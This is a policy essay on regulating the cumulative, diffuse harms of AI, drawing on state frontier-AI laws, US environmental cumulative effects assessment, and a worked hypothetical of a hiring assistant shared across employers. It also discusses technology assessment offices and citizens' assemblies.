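California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), they must also publish frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours, and pay up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require such audits.

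These laws make it harder for a developer to hide an acute danger, but they do little about diffuse ones. California defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If reliance on AI led each of 1,000 hospitals to miss one more cancer a year, the total would be 20 times California's threshold, but no single incident would reach it. From 2027 a state office will publish a yearly summary of reported incidents, which will combine acute harms across companies but will not include diffuse harms like these missed cancers.

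Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act both focus on individual models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

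The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, much as Amodei has proposed. A government limit would avoid the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

Like voluntary pacing, such a limit could give institutions such as arXiv time to prepare, but somebody would first have to work out which institutions needed that time. The power to slow AI down won't help much with diffuse harms unless a public body is also measuring them. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't start for 18 months, and developers will probably have replaced their models several times by then.

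### Cumulative effects assessment

American environmental law has dealt with a similar problem. The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before they go ahead. A project can look harmless in such a study even if it is one of a series that together will ruin a river. In Kleppe v. Sierra Club (1976), the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider pending proposals together if their combined effects would fall on the same region.

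Two years later the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued a general rule requiring agencies to consider what a project would add to the effects of past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever was responsible for them. This included damage from "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time", which is how Odum's marshes were lost.

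The council's 1997 handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under the National Environmental Policy Act*, divides the work into 11 steps. An agency first decides which effects matter, what area and period to study, and which other projects affect the same resource. It then determines how much stress the resource can take, what stresses it is already under, and what baseline to use. Finally, it traces causes and effects, estimates the total effect, looks for less harmful alternatives, and monitors what happens after the decision.

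Under the handbook, agencies should begin with whatever may be harmed. For arXiv, that would mean first working out how many papers the moderators can handle, then counting papers from every source.

The method has known weaknesses, including its dependence on the baseline and boundaries an agency chooses. If half of a marsh is already gone, an agency that compares a project only with what remains may decide that losing another 1% hardly matters. An agency can also make an effect look small by studying a larger area. Filling in 10 hectares destroys 10% of a 100-hectare marsh, but only 0.1% of a county's 10,000 hectares of marshland.

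The studies are also slow. The council found that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. In 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline, which agencies can extend.

In *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*, Duinker and Greig (2006) suggested studying whole regions instead of single projects, because assessments of single projects concentrate on getting the project approved. The American law lets an agency find serious cumulative damage and approve the project anyway. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

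In February 2025 the council withdrew all its regulations under the Act and left agencies to write their own procedures. In May the Supreme Court decided Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. The court held that the board approving the line didn't have to study the additional drilling and refining that might follow, because these were separate projects that the board didn't regulate. It also told judges to defer to agencies on the scope of their reviews.

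An AI developer could reasonably make the same argument about its rivals' products, which is a good reason to give the job to a public body with authority over the whole industry.

### A hiring assistant used by 40% of large employers

In a hypothetical case, 40% of large employers adopt the same AI assistant to screen job applicants. Human reviewers wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants, with different employers rejecting different people. The assistant wrongly rejects only 20%, but every employer that uses it rejects the same people.

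Before the assistant existed, a qualified applicant who tried four large employers had a 0.8% chance of being wrongly rejected by all four. The assistant underrates 20% of qualified applicants. Each of their applications has a 40% chance of going to the assistant, which rejects it, and a 60% chance of going to a human reviewer, who rejects it 30% of the time. Each application is therefore rejected 58% of the time, and all four are rejected 11.3% of the time. Applicants whom the assistant rates correctly are almost never rejected by all four employers. Across all qualified applicants, the chance of four wrongful rejections is now about 2.3%, nearly three times what it was. In a city where all four employers use the assistant, it is 20%. Each employer that adopted the assistant could still truthfully report that its own error rate had fallen from 30% to 20%.

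A cumulative effects assessment would need the following data:

| Step | Data needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide what to protect, such as a qualified applicant's chance of finding work | Views of applicants, employers and unions | Nobody, until a public body asks |
| Set the boundaries | Where people apply, for which jobs, and how far they commute | Job sites and statistical agencies |
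| List the other actions | Which employers use the assistant, and which other tools run on the same model | The assistant's vendor and the model's developer |
| Establish a baseline | Whom employers rejected before they adopted the assistant | Employers, if they kept the records |
| Trace the cause | The assistant's scores and employers' decisions for the same applicants | The vendor and employers |
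| Estimate the total | Applications linked across employers, and applicants' later earnings | Employers, job sites and tax authorities |
| Compare alternatives and monitor | Results from employers that use the assistant in different ways | Employers and the vendor |

No company could do all of this. The vendor comes closest, but it can't see whether the people its assistant rejected found work elsewhere. Recording the baseline is the most urgent step, because federal rules generally require private employers to keep application records for only one year. If an agency begins its study two years after employers adopt the assistant, much of the evidence about how they used to hire may be gone. The boundaries also matter, because a national figure of 2.3% would hide the city where the figure is 20%.

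A count of one vendor's customers might also be too low, because employers that buy competing assistants might still reject many of the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) found that commercial AI systems from different companies tended to fail on the same cases.

The agency could then compare remedies. Suppose every employer in the city had to send a random half of its applicants to human reviewers. The chance that all four employers would wrongly reject a qualified applicant would fall from 20% to 3.6%, but each employer's error rate would rise from 20% to 25%. An employer acting alone would have little reason to do this, because it would make more mistakes and most of the benefit would go to applicants whom other employers hired. A legislature could make a deliberate choice about the cumulative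 effect by deciding whether the trade-off was worthwhile for everyone.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had an office that could have done such a study. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to examine how new technologies would affect society. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The office produced about 750 studies, including one in 1985 on what automation would do to American office work. Its reports usually set out options for Congress without recommending one.

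In 1983 the office studied lie detectors, which employers used to screen staff, and found that existing research didn't establish their validity for that purpose. In 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them on applicants and employees. The study wasn't the only reason, but legislators had expert evidence about the technology and made one decision for nearly every private employer.

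Critics thought the office was too slow and that some of its reports arrived after the debates they were supposed to inform. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year. An office of this kind can't escape Collingridge's dilemma, but a permanent one can collect baselines early and revise its conclusions.

The Government Accountability Office now does some of this work for Congress. Its report *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025) said that definitive statements were difficult to make because the technology was changing quickly and developers didn't disclose some key technical information. Reviving the old office would therefore achieve much more if Congress also gave it the power to demand data.

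### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Experts can estimate how many applicants a shared tool shuts out, but they can't determine how many a society should tolerate. Citizens' assemblies are one way to decide that. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot to hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. The members are not elected, but they have no product to sell, and a good lottery makes them resemble the population.

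Several groups have considered AI this way, with little visible effect on policy. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, convened 50 people to discuss technologies such as facial recognition. They asked for stronger laws, an independent oversight body and minimum standards. In December 2025 the British government began consulting on a specific legal framework for police use of facial recognition. During Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data convened a panel of 11 people, who wanted a global governing body for AI and training to help people adapt at work. The panel had no official role at the summit. Belgium's government brought 60 people together for three weekends in early 2024 to discuss AI in Europe, but EU negotiators had already reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023.

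Meta and Stanford University held a much larger exercise in 2023, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave, a question about product design.

Ireland has shown that a citizens' assembly can matter. In 2016 its parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider abortion, among other subjects. The assembly recommended changing the constitution, a parliamentary committee examined its proposals, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The parliament had asked for the advice before making up its mind and had committed to respond. An assembly on AI and hiring would probably need a similar commitment, as well as figures on the technology's total effect.

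### Objections to public control

Regulators often know less than the companies they regulate. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter praised the staff of the Commission's AI Office but warned that the office had too few of them and that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job". They wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit and a separate team to look ahead.

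This objection is serious when a regulator must judge whether a new model can be controlled. It is weaker for cumulative effects, because the companies don't know the total effect either. In the hiring example, a statistical agency with the power to link records would know more about shut-out applicants than the vendor or any employer. The agency would need legal access and competent statisticians more than it would need people who can build a frontier model.

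Rules can also favour large companies, since a $5 million assessment would cost a firm with $10 billion in revenue 0.05% of that revenue, but would cost a firm with $50 million 10%. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found some evidence of this under the EU's data protection law. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Both changes had faded by the end of the year, except in advertising.

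Legislators can exempt small firms, as the laws in New York and the EU do, but a cumulative harm may come from many small firms. It would be better to require small firms to report a few basic figures and have the public body pay for the analysis. This arrangement wouldn't prevent large companies from influencing the rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged that a draft Anthropic had circulated in Congress was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

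Strict rules in one country may also push activity elsewhere. How much depends on whether a rule applies where companies develop AI or where people use it. A developer might move its training to avoid a national limit on capabilities, but a supermarket can't move its cashiers' jobs abroad to avoid a rule on hiring software. The Digital Services Act likewise applies to services offered in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. A company can respond to such rules by withholding a product, so people there may get useful features later or not at all.

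National rules work less well when the harm crosses borders. If the EU limited how many manuscripts each AI account could draft, arXiv would still receive papers from authors everywhere else. The archive's own cap applies to every author, so institutions facing a worldwide surge in submissions may need help defending themselves more than they need a national law.

### Tests of public control

OpenAI's first assessment under the Digital Services Act will be an early test, but the public may have to wait to see it. The first companies to come under these duties did so in August 2023 and published their assessments in late 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI would publish ChatGPT's in about spring 2028. It would be considerable progress if the assessment covered ordinary chat as well as search, and if the Commission then brought OpenAI and Google together over an effect they share, such as the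 loss of readers at news sites.

A state or a small country could learn more by actually carrying out the hiring assessment. It would require vendors and large employers in one industry to keep their records and send them to its statistics office. Before seeing any results, its legislature would state what share of qualified applicants it was willing to see wrongly rejected everywhere.

If the office couldn't assemble the data within a year or so, the objection that regulators know too little would look much stronger. If legislators learned nothing from the total that employers' own audits hadn't already shown, the exercise wouldn't be worth doing. If the total exceeded the limit and the legislature did nothing, lack of knowledge wouldn't have been the main obstacle. But if the legislature changed the rules and fewer people were shut out, without employers hiring elsewhere instead, a public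 body would have deliberately changed a cumulative effect of AI.
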